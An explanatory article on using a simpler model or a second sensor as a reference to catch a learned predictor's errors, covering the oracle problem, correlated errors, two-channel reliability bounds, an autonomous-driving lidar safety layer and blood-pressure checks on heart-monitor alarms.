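# Checking a learned predictor against a simpler model or a second kind of recording

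## What a consistency check does when the right answer is unknown

A consistency check is a way to find errors in a learned predictor (a model trained on examples) when nobody has the right answers to compare it with. A second source of estimates, called the reference, runs alongside the predictor, and the check raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set tolerance. The reference may be another model, often a simpler one, or an estimate from a different kind of recording of the same event. For example, a blood pressure trace can be paired with an electrocardiogram, or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) with a camera. Software testers developed the method for conventional programs around 1980, before modern machine learning, and much of its vocabulary comes from them.

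### The test oracle problem

Long-term heart monitoring shows the scale of the difficulty. A patient wears a small recorder for days or weeks, and someone then has to search the trace for dangerous rhythms, some of which last only seconds. Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, ran a neural network on 211,010 days of recordings from 14,606 patients. The network labelled every beat, which at an ordinary heart rate means some twenty billion beats. Panels of three experts, mostly cardiologists, checked 5,235 strips of 34 seconds each. Those strips total about two days of signal, or one part in a hundred thousand.

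Certified technicians had already analyzed the same recordings with an older algorithm, which compares each heartbeat with templates. The investigators took the strips for the panels from places where the network, the technicians or both had marked an arrhythmia. If the technicians had found a critical arrhythmia and the network had not, the panel could confirm that the network had missed it. By this count, the network missed a critical arrhythmia in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, and the technicians missed one in 44.3.

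*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) shows why one is needed, using a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false". To judge that output, a tester must know that century years are leap years only if they divide by 400. A tester can look that rule up, but there is no such rule for a heart trace, only a cardiologist with limited hours. The lack of a reliable and affordable way to judge outputs is called the oracle problem.

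In the classic 1982 account, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker observed that some programs were "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". Learned predictors fit this description well, since a hospital with a correct label for every heartbeat would not need the network. The usual term for such programs, "non-testable", is a little too strong. *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) uses it for situations in which applying an oracle is infeasible, but the heart study had an oracle for two days of signal out of 211,010.

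Weyuker and Martin Davis had proposed a remedy in 1981 called the pseudo-oracle, a second program that a different team writes independently to do the same job, perhaps in a different language. The tester runs both programs on the same input and accepts the result if the outputs match. Nobody will ship the second program, so it can be slow, and the team can use whichever language makes it quickest to write. Using several such programs and taking a vote among them is called N-version programming. The comparison depends on the two programs being independent because, as Patel and Hierons point out, it passes if both contain faults that lead to the same wrong output. When the outputs differ, the tester cannot tell from the comparison alone which program to repair.

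The idea carried over to learned models with little change. *Machine Learning Testing*, a 2019 survey of 144 papers, lists cross-referencing, the comparison of one model's output with another's, among the main types of test oracle. In their 2026 classification, Mughal and Bilal rename the pseudo-oracle "reference-differential" and grade it by how independent the reference is. A separately developed program ranks highest, and the consensus of a set of programs written by one language model ranks lowest.

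### Alarms, errors and the four cases

A predictor and a reference each classify a strip as either containing an arrhythmia or not. Each can be right or wrong, which gives four cases. In an invented example with 10,000 strips, the predictor is wrong on 200 and the reference on 600, including 80 strips on which both are wrong.

| Predictor | Reference | Outputs | Alarm | Strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
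| right | right | match | no | 9,280 |
| wrong | right | differ | yes | 120 |
| right | wrong | differ | yes (false alarm) | 520 |
| wrong | wrong | match | no (silent shared error) | 80 |

A false alarm occurs when the check flags a case the predictor got right. A shared error is a case where the predictor and the reference are both wrong, and the check misses it if their wrong answers match. Here there are only two possible answers, so two wrong systems always agree and the check misses every shared error.

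The check's precision is the share of alarms that point to a real predictor error, here 120 out of 640, or 19%. Its recall is the share of the predictor's errors that raise an alarm, here 120 out of 200, or 60%. Although the reference in this example is three times as error-prone as the predictor, a reviewer who works through the alarms finds a predictor error in about one strip in five, compared with one in fifty in a random sample. Without labels, nobody can fill in the last column, and an operator can count only the 640 strips with differing outputs and the 9,360 with matching ones.

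Barr and colleagues use stricter terms for the same two failings. They call a test oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A consistency check is unsound if it misses shared errors, and incomplete if it raises false alarms.

With more than two possible answers, there is a fifth case, in which both systems are wrong and their answers differ. The check is right to raise an alarm here, because the predictor did err. Such alarms add to both precision and recall, though copying the reference's answer would only replace one mistake with another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often wrong answers match. Among 71 language models on 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, where random choice would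 give a third. On a second collection, in which most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice. An exact comparison would therefore have caught about 40% of shared errors in the first collection and 58% in the second. Some pairs were far worse. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 matched on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has stated any relationship between them. Comparing these two models would catch almost none of their shared errors.

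*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses an even more direct measure. Among cases where at least one of two models was wrong, it computes the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. A consistency check would miss these errors because the models agree. In four example pairs, the share ranged from 2% to 46%.

If the output is a number, such as a blood pressure, two estimates match if they differ by no more than a set tolerance. So two estimates that are both 20 units too high match perfectly.

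### Confidence scores, metamorphic tests and ensembles

Many predictors supply a measure of their own confidence, and low confidence is a reasonable warning. But this measure comes from the same model that makes the errors, so it can't flag an error made with high confidence. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a small language model, Llama-3-8B, which confidently answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942 instead of 1941. A second small model, Qwen2.5-7B, assigned that answer a low probability. Gorbett and Jana scored answers by how improbable, on average, the second model rated the first model's words, and tested how often this score ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one. On a broad multiple-choice exam it did so 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the first model's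 own uncertainty and 50% for chance. On trivia questions the first model's own uncertainty was sometimes the better guide. With Llama and Qwen again as the first and second models, it reached 89%, compared with 77% for the score based on Qwen.

Asking one model the same question many times does not solve this problem. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts on 77% of the questions. The majority answer was wrong for 48% of those questions.

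A metamorphic test also needs no labels, and it needs no reference. The tester runs one system on two or more related inputs and checks a relation that should hold between the outputs. For a program that computes the sine function, the outputs for x and π − x should be equal, whatever they are. Patel and Hierons give the example of a self-service checkout, where a basket with two of the same product should cost more than a basket with one. A consistency check instead runs different systems on the same input, so the two methods miss different faults. A sine program that returned exactly twice the right value would pass the π − x test on every input, but a single comparison with another sine program would expose the fault. If both programs had the same fault for large x, comparing them would not reveal it, but the metamorphic test might.

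Ensembles are the easiest method to mistake for a consistency check, because they also run several models on one input. They combine the outputs, by averaging or majority vote, to get a better answer, and an ordinary vote discards the disagreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, because on average 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on 14.1% of them (98.4 minus 84.3) the vote was wrong while some model in the minority had the correct answer. Flagging every question on which the models disagreed would therefore have caught about nine tenths of the vote's errors. It would probably also have flagged many questions that the vote got right, since 15 models seldom agree unanimously on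 anything difficult.

### The asymmetry between disagreement and agreement

If only one answer can be right and two systems give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. No labels are needed for that inference, nor any assumption about how either system works. It even yields a count. In the example above, 640 disagreements mean at least 640 errors between the two systems, so one of them must have made 320 or more. (It was the reference, but the count does not reveal that.)

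The condition about a single right answer is easy to overlook. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) took programming-contest problems, each with several programs that the contest sites had accepted as correct, and ran those programs on test inputs derived largely from language models' suggestions. Two doctoral students in software engineering then jointly judged 300 of the inputs on which the accepted programs disagreed. Based on their judgements, an estimated 94% of such inputs were invalid, meaning that the problem statement did not allow them and there was no right output. Only about 4% were clearly valid, and only in those cases did the disagreement expose a fault in an accepted program. Similarly, a heart trace recorded with a loose electrode may have no readable rhythm for either system to get right.

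Agreement does not support a comparable inference. Its value as evidence depends on how many errors the two systems share, which cannot be determined from the matching outputs. The next table keeps the predictor at 200 errors and the reference at 600, and changes only the number they share. If the errors were independent, meaning that one system's failure did not change the chance of the other's, we would expect both systems to fail on 2% × 6% of the 10,000 strips, or 12.

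| Shared errors | Alarms | Precision | Recall | Predictor's error rate where outputs match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (independent) | 776 | 24% | 94% | 0.13% |
| 80 | 640 | 19% | 60% | 0.85% |
| 200 (reference fails whenever predictor does) | 400 | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

The predictor's overall error rate is 2%. If the check's errors are independent of the predictor's, a match cuts the chance of an error to about a fifteenth of that. If the check shares all of the predictor's errors, a match raises the chance very slightly above 2%, and every alarm is false. Alarms also become less frequent as the check shares more errors and gets worse, so an operator who sees few alarms may be wrongly reassured.

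Real systems can differ greatly from the top row of the table. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines language models that judge which of two answers is better. With only two choices, two models that are both wrong always agree, so a consistency check misses every shared error. Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, where independent errors would give zero. The correlation was 0.07 between a leading model and one with openly available weights. For the strips in the table, a correlation of 0.42 would mean about 150 shared errors and a recall of roughly a quarter.

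The heart study has the same limitation, which Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. They counted a miss by the network only where the technicians had found the arrhythmia. If both overlooked some arrhythmias, the figure of 3.2 missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients is too low because it omits those cases.

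## Choosing a simpler model as the reference

A reference can be much less accurate than the predictor and still find its errors, as in the invented example of the heart strips. Its usefulness depends on how often it is wrong where the predictor is wrong and how often it is wrong where the predictor is right. With only two possible answers, checking alarms finds more errors on average than checking the same number of random cases whenever these two rates add up to less than 100%. In the example, the rates were 40% (80 of 200 strips) and 5.3% (520 of 9,800).

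People can also analyse a simple reference, an advantage that accuracy alone does not provide. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a program fails on fewer than one input in 10,000 takes about 30,000 test cases without a failure, and each further factor of ten in reliability takes ten times as many. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that where people need very high confidence, engineers must thoroughly understand how the critical components work inside as well as test them. They write in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) that, on this view, nobody can assure the accuracy of a perception system built by machine learning. Engineers may still be able to understand a small program that checks it.

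Simple programs also tend to fail for different reasons than learned models do. A neural obstacle detector learns from labelled examples which patterns usually mean a car or a pedestrian, and it can miss an object unlike anything in its training data. A clustering algorithm groups neighbouring lidar returns regardless of what they come from. It fails for geometrical reasons, such as when an obstacle is too low for enough laser beams to hit it, and, like the neural detector, it fails if the lidar records nothing.

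Finally, the reference only needs to judge one property of the output. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) found public investigation reports for four fatal collisions of vehicles under automated control. In three, the system had not detected a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the system kept reclassifying a pedestrian and eventually disregarded the person. A car can brake for an obstacle without knowing what it is, so a reference that never classifies anything cannot fail the way the Tempe system did.

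### Four kinds of simpler reference

A classical algorithm follows steps that a programmer wrote, without any training. Examples are the template-matching program in the heart study and lidar clustering. Such algorithms are fast. The one Bansal and colleagues chose handles about 170,000 lidar points in 40 milliseconds on a single core of a small embedded computer. Their weakness is that somebody has to set the thresholds by hand. *HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) describes this difficulty on a driverless racing car, whose clustering program counts a group of points as an object only above a minimum size. If the minimum is too low, the program mistakes stray points from the ground for obstacles, and the car may swerve. If it is too high, the program can miss an opponent, and the car may cut back in too early after overtaking. A setting in between reduces both errors but does not eliminate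 them.

A physical formula is shorter still and needs no data, but it usually only narrows the range of possible answers. Malvezzi, Pestarino and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing*, work with cars that approach 80 metres per second, or 8 metres in a tenth of a second. If a detector places the same car 50 metres further on after a tenth of a second, at least one of the two positions is wrong. A gap of 7 metres is physically possible, but both positions could still be wrong. Engineers can add equations to narrow the range further, but the reference then becomes a complex program itself. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the example of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe distances between vehicles.

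A slow exhaustive program can serve as the reference when a task has an exact definition and only the search for the answer is hard. For example, a learned model might propose the order in which a van should make its deliveries. For 10 stops there are about 3.6 million possible orders, and a program that tries a million per second finds the shortest route in under four seconds. Because the program tries every order, its answer is correct unless the code has a bug. The same program needs 15 days for 15 stops and about 77,000 years for 20. It can therefore check the model only on small cases, and will miss faults that appear only on large ones. The method also doesn't work for questions such as whether a heart trace shows an arrhythmia, because there is nothing to enumerate.

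The remaining option is a small learned model, which works wherever there are examples to train on and takes little enough compute to run on every input. However, it gives up most of the advantages of simplicity. Nobody can state the limits of a network even when it has a tenth as many parameters as the predictor, and if it learned from the same data, it may have learned the same mistakes. Harder and colleagues kept deep learning out of their safety checks because it offers no guarantees. A small model may still be the best reference available, as it often is for language models, but its users can rely only on a measured failure rate, which supports much weaker conclusions than an analysis does.

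### Littlewood and Rushby's argument

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how much weaker. Their example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of software, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages spare components. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor has to shut down. The secondary system does much less and uses wiring instead of software. It is simple enough that it might have no design faults.

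Channel A is the complex system and channel B is the simple one. pA is the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. B is "perfect" if it will never have a critical failure, however long it is used, and pB is the probability that B is not perfect. The argument leaves out hardware breakdowns because engineers understand them better. It has four steps.

1. The reactor fails to shut down only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
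2. A perfect B never fails. Both can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Nobody knows how an imperfect B would behave, so Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does. The chance of a joint failure is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B either has a critical fault or does not, and this stays the same from one demand to the next. For given values of pA and pB, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A fails on the next demand. The two events are independent, so the chance of both is pA × pB.

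If pA is 1/1,000 and pB is 1/100, the chance that both channels fail on a given demand is at most 1/100,000. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the last step with two urns. One holds all possible demands, with black balls for those that make A fail. The other holds all the programs that B's developers might have produced, with black balls for the flawed ones. The colour of the ball drawn from one urn doesn't affect the colour of the ball drawn from the other.

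The figure of 1/100,000 is an average over our uncertainty about B. There is a 99% chance that B is perfect and the two channels never fail together, and a 1% chance that they fail together as often as once in 1,000 demands. More operating experience might show which is true, but the plant's owners have to decide before they have it.

The same multiplication is wrong for two ordinary failure rates. Suppose A and B are both complex programs, and each fails on one demand in 1,000. The product would be one in a million. But some demands are harder than others, and programs that different teams wrote separately tend to fail on the same hard ones. If 1% of demands are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of these and on no others, each still has a failure rate of 1/1,000. Even if the two fail independently within the hard group, they fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of demands, which is one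 in 10,000, or a hundred times the product. The general formula is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θA, θB),

where θA and θB are the chances that each channel fails on a particular demand, and the covariance measures how far these chances rise and fall together. Testing each channel by itself does not reveal the covariance. With a possibly perfect B the term disappears, because B's imperfection is a fact about the whole program and has no hard or easy demands.

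In a consistency check, unlike in a reactor, the reference is only a monitor that raises an alarm and does not do the predictor's job. Littlewood and Rushby also analyze this arrangement and get a result of the same form. The rate of critical failures without an alarm is at most the predictor's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus the rate of failures in anything the two share, such as a sensor. A monitor with even a 1/1,000 chance of being imperfect would greatly reduce undetected failures.

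The predictor does not help prevent false alarms, because the monitor can raise one on its own. If a false alarm would have serious consequences, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the chance of the monitor having a fault that causes one may need to be as low as one in a million. If tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise false alarms, a chance of about one in 1,000 could be enough.

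### Limits of the argument

The bound holds for known values of pA and pB, but in practice people can only estimate them, and the two estimates may be linked. An assessor who sees channel A fail in testing may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, which also raises doubts about B. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the project went well, with pA at 0.2/1,000 and pB at 0.2/100, or badly, with pA at 1.8/1,000 and pB at 1.8/100. The averages are still 1/1,000 and 1/100, but the average of the product is 1.64/100,000, not the 1/100,000 found by multiplying the averages.

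To allow for this, Littlewood and Rushby add a term C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, and assume that such a fault always makes the system fail. The bound becomes C + (1 − C) × pA × pB. They suggest 1/100,000 for C, which is also the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. With the earlier numbers, the total is about 2/100,000, twice the simple product. Improving the channels can't bring the total below C. If pA and pB were both 1/10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly above 1/100,000.

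A later method, by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, avoids C and uses the assessor's confidence in each estimate. Its rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Someone who is 95% sure that pA is below 1/10,000, and 90% sure that pB is below 1/10,000, can be 85% sure that the system's failure rate is below one in 100 million.

It is also hard to estimate pB. Littlewood and Rushby consider 1/100 to 1/10,000 credible for a well-analysed channel, but they acknowledge that nobody had experience making such estimates. Testing is of limited help. Zhao and colleagues point out that a program that passes a long run of tests without failure may be perfect, but it may also be one that fails extremely rarely. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an endless run of successes does not raise confidence in perfection.

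They settle for "quasi-perfect", which means that B's failure rate is below some small number ε. A reactor with two demands a year faces 100 over a 50-year lifetime, so an ε of 1/10,000 gives a 99% chance of no failure in that time. The bound becomes ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB, where pB is now the chance that B is not quasi-perfect. With this ε and the earlier values of pA and pB, the bound is about 11/100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the ε term. So an ε that is small enough for one channel's lifetime can be far too large for this calculation.

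Even a monitor that works perfectly helps little if it checks the wrong property. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty. Other tanks held plenty of fuel, but a fault had kept the fuel computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level and could generate a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed, probably because the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. That would have given a much earlier alarm, and it seems unlikely to give many false ones.

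The opposite error occurred on American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997. A monitor on the Airbus A300 treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and so as a sign of a failed data connection. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor, working as specified, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were fighting to recover. This is a particular danger with physical formulas, because a limit that holds in normal operation may fail in an emergency, when people need the instruments.

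Flight 903 also shows why an alarm has to lead to a safe state. A reactor can shut down safely, and an unnecessary shutdown mainly costs money. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so another system or a pilot has to take over the lost function. A false alarm about fuel distribution would only send the crew to a checklist, but an automatic reset in a stall could have caused the loss of the aircraft.

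### Perception simplex

Bansal and colleagues applied a similar idea to a learned predictor. Their design, perception simplex, runs a classical lidar algorithm called Depth Clustering beside the neural obstacle detector of Apollo 5.0, Baidu's driving software. Each time either output changes, a short program checks whether the neural detector's output covers each obstacle that Depth Clustering has found. If it doesn't cover one, the program works out whether the car and the obstacle could collide within the time the car needs to stop, and brakes if they could.

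The comparison checks only whether the neural detector missed an obstacle that the simpler model found, so an object that the neural detector alone reports raises no alarm. It also ignores most of the neural detector's output. An obstacle counts as found if its reported distance is accurate to within a set error and the output marks the stretch of road it blocks. Distance errors matter for safety only when an obstacle seems further away than it is, which may cause a collision, because the opposite error only makes the ride somewhat less comfortable.

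The analysis covers the step where Depth Clustering separates obstacles from the ground. A rotating lidar sends out a stack of laser beams at fixed angles. The algorithm works up each column of returns, calculating the slope from each point to the next. On a flat road the slope is zero. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair of points to the next, the algorithm labels the upper point and everything above it in the column as an obstacle.

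If two successive beams strike an upright obstacle, the slope between those two points is 90 degrees. The slope has gone from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps, so at least one step must have been 45 degrees or more, and detection is certain. If only one beam strikes the obstacle, detection depends on the distance and the angle. Beams spread apart as they travel, so the minimum height at which detection is certain grows with distance, and Bansal and colleagues bounded it with a straight line. They extended the analysis to leaning obstacles, obstacles with a gap beneath them, sloping roads and errors in the measured range. For the lidar used in a public dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, the minimum height stayed below half a metre out to the sensor's limit of 75 metres in the cases they plotted.

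The guarantee depends on several conditions. Each beam must return from the first solid object it meets, which can fail with very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces and in dust, smoke, rain or fog. By their rule of thumb, haze cuts the range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, so dense fog would reduce a range of 75 metres to 75 centimetres. The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to strike it, about 17 centimetres at full range. At least one beam must also reach the ground in front of the obstacle, which excludes obstacles closer than 6.7 metres unless the car has lower sensors as well.

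Bansal and colleagues used the detection distance and the car's braking power to calculate a speed below which the car can always stop for a stationary obstacle that the neural detector has missed. For a simulated car braking at 7.5 metres per second squared behind a saloon car, the limit was 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres per hour. At that speed, the car stops within about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres. The calculation allowed 0.01 seconds for computing, but the worst times they measured for detection and fault handling add up to nearly 0.05 seconds, which would lower the limit by about 0.3 metres per second.

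They then tested Depth Clustering on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from the Waymo data.

| Stage of the test | Labelled obstacles |
|---|---|
| All obstacles in the 16 scenes | 98,224 |
| Not too close for the lidar to see the ground in front | 93,030 |
| At risk of collision with the car | 7,565 |
| Found by Depth Clustering in the automatic comparison | 7,402 |
| Apparent misses | 163 |
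| Real misses after inspection by hand | 0 |

In 153 of the apparent misses, the human-drawn label was larger than the obstacle or out of place. In the other 10, the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes over successive frames. Zero real misses in 7,565 independent cases would put the miss rate below about 0.04% with 95% confidence. The evidence here is weaker because the same vehicle appears in many frames, so the cases are not independent. The test did not measure how often Depth Clustering reports obstacles that do not exist.

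The second test consisted of 2,400 simulated runs towards a vehicle in the car's path, at starting speeds of 5 to 40 metres per second and distances of 10 to 100 metres. In a third of the runs, the experimenters deleted the obstacle from the neural detector's output. Below 17.71 metres per second, the car in these runs collided only when even braking from the first instant could not have prevented it. Above that speed, it collided more often than a car that braked from the first instant. In a separate run without a deliberate fault, false detections by Depth Clustering caused some extra braking but had little effect on the car's speed.

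These results support the calculation, but they do not show that Depth Clustering is a perfect channel in Littlewood and Rushby's sense. Their pB would have to cover the whole reference, and the proof covers only ground removal. The algorithm then groups points and filters out noise, and a mistake in either step could still lose a real obstacle. The design can also respond only by braking. If a deer jumps into the road and the neural detector finds it, the simple layer does not intervene, even if the car then hits the deer, because the layer cannot determine whether swerving would be worse.

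### Racing cars that merge the two outputs

Several autonomous racing teams already run clustering beside a neural detector and could check one against the other, but they merge the outputs instead. Harder and colleagues' car, which raced in the Indy Autonomous Challenge in the United States, feeds the outputs of a clustering program, a neural network and a radar detector into a Kalman filter, which combines them into a single estimate according to their uncertainty. In one overtaking run, the merged output lost the opponent several times and also wrongly placed it a safe distance behind. To fix this, the team let the car cut back in only if enough of the latest distance readings exceeded 30 metres. This rule compares the merged output with its own recent values, so it filters out brief errors but not lasting ones.

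The Technical University of Munich's car, which won the first Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League final in 2024, also runs the two methods on lidar data and merges the results. Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues (2026) explain in *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* that a filter first cuts each scan from 200,000 points to about 4,000 by removing dust, reflections and everything outside the track. Both detectors use only the remaining points, so if the filter removed an opponent's car by mistake, both would miss it and comparing them would not reveal the error. Harder and colleagues give their network the raw scan and use the filtered scan only for the clustering program, which would make a comparison more informative.

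Malvezzi and colleagues, whose car raced in Abu Dhabi in 2025, use neural networks for the cameras and lidar and simple clustering for the radar. Their program matches detections so it can combine them, for example by adding the radar's speed measurement to a lidar box. If a detection matches no known object, the program starts tracking a new one, so a disagreement adds another car to track and raises no alarm.

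Merging the sensors' outputs makes sense during a race, because the sensors work best at different distances and a car at 70 metres per second has no easy way to reach a safe state. Harder and colleagues warn that locking the brakes at high speed can send the car into a spin. But a team can still record the disagreements before merging and examine them after the race, when a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of someone's time.

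### A procedure for judging a candidate

The following procedure puts these points in an order in which a cheap step can rule out a candidate before an expensive one begins.

1. Write down the failure that matters and the one property of the output that would reveal it. Start from the harm, as with the distribution of fuel on the A340, and not from the predictor's specification, which may itself be wrong. Then look for normal or emergency conditions in which the property would give the wrong answer, such as a fast roll in a real stall.

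2. To judge whether the candidate is simple enough, ask someone who did not write it to state the conditions under which it cannot get that property wrong, and to prove it if possible. List every part of the program that the proof leaves out, including filters and the comparison itself. If nobody can state such conditions, the candidate may still be useful, but it has an ordinary failure rate, and nobody should multiply that by the predictor's.

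3. To judge whether it is competent enough, run it on labelled cases in which the failure could do harm. Measure its error rate separately where the predictor is right and where it is wrong, and reject the candidate if the two add up to 100% or more. A predictor that errs once in 1,000 cases will supply only about ten errors in 10,000, so it helps to collect known failures from elsewhere. Break the results down by conditions as well. Malvezzi and colleagues cite a Korean racing team whose lidar clustering was best below 50 metres, while beyond 100 metres only its radar was of any use. Then convert the false alarms into a workload: at ten frames per second, one false alarm in 10,000 frames means 3.6 an hour.

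4. To judge whether it is separate enough, list everything that the candidate and the predictor have in common, from sensors, clocks and filters to training data, labels and written requirements. Where possible, break each shared part on purpose and see whether the check raises an alarm. The fault has to go in before the two paths divide. Deleting an obstacle from the neural detector's output, as in the perception simplex simulations, tests the comparison and the brakes. Deleting it from the lidar scan tests whether the reference can notice anything that the predictor cannot, and if both use only that scan, the answer is no.

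## Choosing a second kind of recording as the reference

A loose electrode can produce a flat line while the heart beats normally. A second model, even a simpler one written by someone else, will probably report a stopped heart too, because its only input is the same flat line. A pressure sensor in an artery would still show a pulse. A second kind of recording can therefore expose faults in the original recording, which another model using the same data cannot do.

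A second kind of recording can catch many errors that a second model on the same recording would miss. The heart predictor in the earlier example made 200 errors in 10,000 strips. Suppose 60 of them came from faults in the trace that would mislead any program. A second model on the same trace would make the same 60 errors, so the check's recall could not exceed 70%. A reference that used blood pressure, and was wrong on 2% of strips for unrelated reasons, would miss about one of the 60. A second sensor can therefore reduce the term for shared failures in Littlewood and Rushby's bound for monitors, which a better program reading the same trace cannot do.

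### When one recording can check another

Both sensors have to respond to the same event. An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity, and a sensor in an artery records the pressure wave that follows each contraction, so both traces change if the heart stops. A balloon pump in the aorta supports a weak heart by inflating and deflating with each beat. This undermines the condition because the pressure trace then reflects the pump's activity as well as the heart's.

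The disturbances in the two recordings also need different causes. A loose electrode spoils the electrocardiogram but not the pressure trace, while a clot in the catheter spoils only the pressure trace. The causes are rarely completely separate, though. A patient who thrashes can disturb both sensors at once, and dense fog degrades both a camera and a lidar.

Finally, the second estimate has to be computed without using the first. Suppose a program looked for a pulse in the pressure trace only where the electrocardiogram showed a heartbeat. Any heartbeat missing from the electrocardiogram would also be missing from the pulse count, so the two heart rates would match even though both were too low.

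Either recording can be the reference, depending on which output is being tested. Zong, Moody and Mark (2004) tested blood pressure alarms against the electrocardiogram. Their program rejected 159 of the 162 false alarms in its test data.

A second sensor has its own faults. *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment* (2026) reports on a wristband that shines light into the skin and raises an alert when it finds no pulse. It gave three false alerts, each lasting 1 to 2.5 minutes, although the patients were sedated and still. In two of them, the green-light signal was weak, but the red and infrared signals from the same wristband still showed a waveform. A reference like this needs its own quality test, so that a weak signal does not count as evidence of a missing pulse.

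### Heart alarms and the arterial pulse

Intensive care monitors sound an alarm when a program finds a dangerous rhythm in the electrocardiogram. Many of these alarms are false, and staff who hear too many of them respond more slowly. *Reducing False Alarm Rates for Critical Arrhythmias Using the Arterial Blood Pressure Waveform* (Aboukhalil, Nielsen and colleagues, 2008) tested whether the pressure trace could identify false alarms. The alarms came from a commercial monitor with a conventional algorithm, not a learned model. This kind of check uses only the monitor's output, so it would work the same way on a neural network. But a network would make different errors, so the study's success rates might not carry over.

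The investigators began with 8,636 critical alarms from 496 patients. Their eleven reviewers were a physician, four signal-processing experts and six graduate students trained in the heart's electrical activity. Two reviewers independently examined all the traces around each alarm and marked it as true, false or ambiguous. Both gave the same verdict of true or false for 74% of the alarms, and an experienced physician or research engineer settled the rest. The team then removed repeated alarms, alarms without usable recordings and 49 patients with balloon pumps. That left 5,386 alarms from 447 patients, and 2,302 of those alarms (42.7%) were false.

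The reviewers could see the pressure trace when they assigned the labels, and the program used the same trace. If a misleading trace led both to make the same wrong rejection, the study would count that rejection as correct.

When the monitor sounds an alarm, the program takes 17 seconds of the pressure trace, 13 from before the alarm and 4 from after it. For the three fast-rhythm alarms, it first tests whether the pulses look normal, and if too many do not, it keeps the alarm. It skips this test when the alarm is for a stopped or very slow heart, because in those cases it checks for missing pulses. It then applies a different rule to each type of alarm.

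| Alarm from the electrocardiogram | The program rejects it if the pressure trace shows | False alarms rejected | True alarms rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole: no heartbeat for about 4 seconds | no gap between pulses longer than 3 seconds | 93.5% | 0% |
| Extreme bradycardia: fewer than 40 beats a minute | a rate clearly above the alarm limit, even over the three longest gaps | 81.0% | 0% |
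| Extreme tachycardia: more than 140 beats a minute | a rate more than 20 below the alarm limit, even over the shortest gap | 63.7% | 0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia: five or more beats in a row from the lower chambers, at 100 a minute or faster | a rate below 80, even over the shortest gap | 33.0% | 9.4% |
| Ventricular fibrillation: a quivering waveform for at least 4 seconds | a rate below 150 over the seven shortest gaps | 58.2% | 0% |

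The program rejected 59.7% of all the false alarms, or about 1,370. It also rejected about 95 true alarms, all for ventricular tachycardia. If we treat the program as a consistency check, a false bedside alarm is an error by the predictor, and rejecting a true alarm is a false positive by the check. The check's recall for false bedside alarms was therefore about 60%, and its precision was about 94%.

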